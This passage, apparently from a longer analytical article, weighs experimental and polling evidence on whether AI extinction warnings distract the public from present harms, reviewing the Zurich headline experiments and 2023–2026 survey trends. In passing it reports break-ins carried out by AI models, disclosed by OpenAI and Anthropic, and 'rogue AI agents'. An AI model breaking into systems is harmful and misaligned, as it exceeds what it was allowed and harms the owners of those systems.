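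Lennard sets aside what the executives believe, so her argument depends on the effect of their warnings. The warnings could influence readers, newsrooms or legislatures. Researchers can test the effect on readers with an experiment.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

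In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening lines about existential threats from AI. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three ratings, labelled capability, likelihood and impact in the table.

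| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
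| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, chance alone would push three or four p-values below 0.05, so they adjusted the values upwards to compensate.

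The extinction headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for present harms also rose in six of the seven estimates, although only one of those rises is statistically reliable. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is May's fall of 0.42 points in how significant people thought present harms would be, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It deserves attention, but it did not recur in the larger third study. A rough calculation from that study's published p-value puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A fall as large as May's is therefore unlikely, though a very small one is possible.

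Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of both about equally, even though the death of everyone would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps they gave a high score to anything serious. The impact scale seems to distinguish poorly between degrees of harm, which is another reason not to give much weight to the one negative result.

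The article's title is a little stronger than its evidence. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was similarly careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

### What a single exposure leaves out

The questionnaire may have missed some of the distraction it was meant to detect, because rating present harms made every participant think about them. A distracted person might still call biased software a serious problem when asked, but not think of it otherwise. Agenda-setting researchers avoid this problem by asking people to name the issues that concern them most, as McCombs and Shaw did in Chapel Hill.

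The first experiment also began after a year of warnings in the news. Five more headlines may have added little to what participants had already absorbed, and the control group had seen the same news. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of a few more headlines than about the effect of months of coverage.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open a larger gap, which is what happens to institutions' funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Suppose a newspaper's only AI reporter spends a week on Jacob Coxon's resignation and postpones an investigation of mortgage software. Its readers would care about discrimination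 as much as before, but they would not learn about that case. A congressional committee might likewise postpone a hearing on facial recognition to hold one on superintelligence.

However, limited attention doesn't guarantee that present harms will get less of it. The story about Coxon might replace one about a football club's finances, or lead an editor to hire a second AI reporter. Lennard's example also fits her argument poorly. Most Americans came to oppose local data centres in early 2026, after nearly three years of prominent extinction warnings. The opposition might have grown faster without the warnings, but they did not prevent it. To show crowding out, a researcher would have to count stories, hearings and bills about present harms before and after September 2026, and compare the change with what would have been expected anyway.

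### Frames, messengers and parties

Advocates who want people to act need more than slightly higher survey ratings. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the think tank CFG and two partner organisations, argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. It suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. According to the paper, concern rises when a message is about something closer to them, such as losing a job.

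This is compatible with the Zurich experiments, since people can believe in a danger without acting on it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025. It found that 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and that 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. CFG's paper is about how to campaign, and its advice to talk about jobs would be useful to a campaigner whether or not job loss is the greatest danger. A reporter should use the evidence to decide which harm to stress.

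Who gives a warning may affect people's beliefs as much as the harm it describes. In 2023, 69 percent of Americans in a YouGov poll supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. YouGov had told them that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Mentioning the signatories may have raised support, but the poll can't show by how much because it used only one version of the question. A pollster could measure the effect by leaving the signatories out for a random half of the sample. To test whether the speaker's party matters, the pollster could attribute the same warning to Ted Cruz for half the sample and to Bernie Sanders for the other half.

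Without such a test, the only evidence comes from differences between groups. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If news of the warnings had persuaded everyone who heard it, conservatives should have become more worried too. They may have heard different news, or trusted the people giving the warnings less.

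Democrats and Republicans were already divided before President Trump's "hoax" posts. In March 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race. A week after the posts, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The second gap is much wider, but the polls asked different questions, so they don't show that the division grew. The parties were closer on another question in May 2026, when 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast.

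### Did opinion move in September 2026?

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." Of all adults surveyed, 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

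The words "future", "could" and "potentially" make it easy to agree. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can reasonably be somewhat concerned, so the result does not mean that 73 percent of Americans expect AI to kill them. Quinnipiac also gave no earlier figure for comparison. Setting its result beside other polls produces an apparent trend that is mostly a change of wording:

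| Date | What the poll measured | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | The same | 43% |
| October 2025 | Belief that AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| March 2026 | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

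A reporter who left out the March poll could show fear of extinction rising steeply from November 2023. With that poll included, fear seems to fall by 12 points in five months and then rise by 32 points in six, and neither swing is believable as a change in opinion.

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 people in April and put the same question to 1,989 in November, so the first two rows can be compared. Between the two polls, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the leaders of the main AI companies signed the 22-word statement on extinction, but concern did not rise. The April poll is an imperfect baseline because the open letter calling for a pause had appeared just before it, but any effect of the later warnings had apparently faded by November.

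Other repeated survey questions suggest that general attitudes respond slowly. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who are more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and then hardly moved. In June 2026 it was 52 percent again.

Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found more change. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Semafor reported that the share was nearly half among adults under 30. These changes preceded Coxon's resignation, so part of any increase in September may have continued an existing trend.

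Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent said it would do more harm, which Quinnipiac called "little changed" from March. A month of alarming news had little visible effect on that judgement. Fear of catastrophe could still have grown, because someone may find AI useful today and dread what comes later, as Coxon did.

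Several pollsters did see concern rising. YouGov concluded this from its poll of 18–21 September, and Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) the next day. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week of warnings in Britain, where concern was already high. In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, 75 percent said they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Worry therefore probably rose in September, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

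Some news organisations claimed more than the polls they reported could support. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the result as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and apparently about the same poll, described people who saw a moderate risk. Seeing a risk is different from being afraid, since most drivers know they could crash but are not afraid whenever they drive. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further. According to the article's summary, most Americans "are buying" AI leaders' warnings, but a single poll cannot show where people got an opinion or whether they held it a month earlier. The claim is also doubtful because 74 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in those leaders.

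### News, posts, break-ins and electricity bills

Even a perfect pair of polls, one from August and one from late September, would not show whether Coxon's post on X or the news coverage changed people's minds. The warning appeared in a newspaper and on X within minutes, and The Daily Wire listed *Variety* and NBC News among the outlets that soon ran similar stories. Either one could also have led people to the other. To begin to separate their effects, pollsters would have to ask people what they had seen and in what order.

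Any increase in worry may also have been a response to the break-ins by AI models rather than to the prediction of extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in July, but many people probably first heard of them in September, when reporters used them to explain Coxon's fears. Quinnipiac's summary introduces the 73 percent figure by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that combines the break-ins with the prediction.

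People who are angry about data centres may agree with almost any criticism of the AI industry, including extinction warnings that have nothing to do with electricity bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a February poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern about AI, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. If this anger had surged in September, the share who expected AI to harm them in daily life should have risen too, but it barely did. Anger over data centres is a better explanation for the souring of opinion that Gallup found earlier in the year.

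The polls also provide little evidence that talk of extinction made people forget other dangers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow its development rather than stop it.

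Only the Zurich experiment supports a causal claim with random assignment. It found that reading a few extinction headlines makes people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, without consistently reducing how seriously they take present harms. The September coverage probably raised concern too, since worry seems to have increased while the warnings were in the news. Nobody can yet measure that effect or say how much of it came from journalists, Coxon's post or the break-ins. Quinnipiac could learn more by asking its survival question again after a few months with little coverage of the warnings. A drop in concern would suggest that the news had raised it, while a figure still near 73 percent would suggest that people had formed a lasting view.
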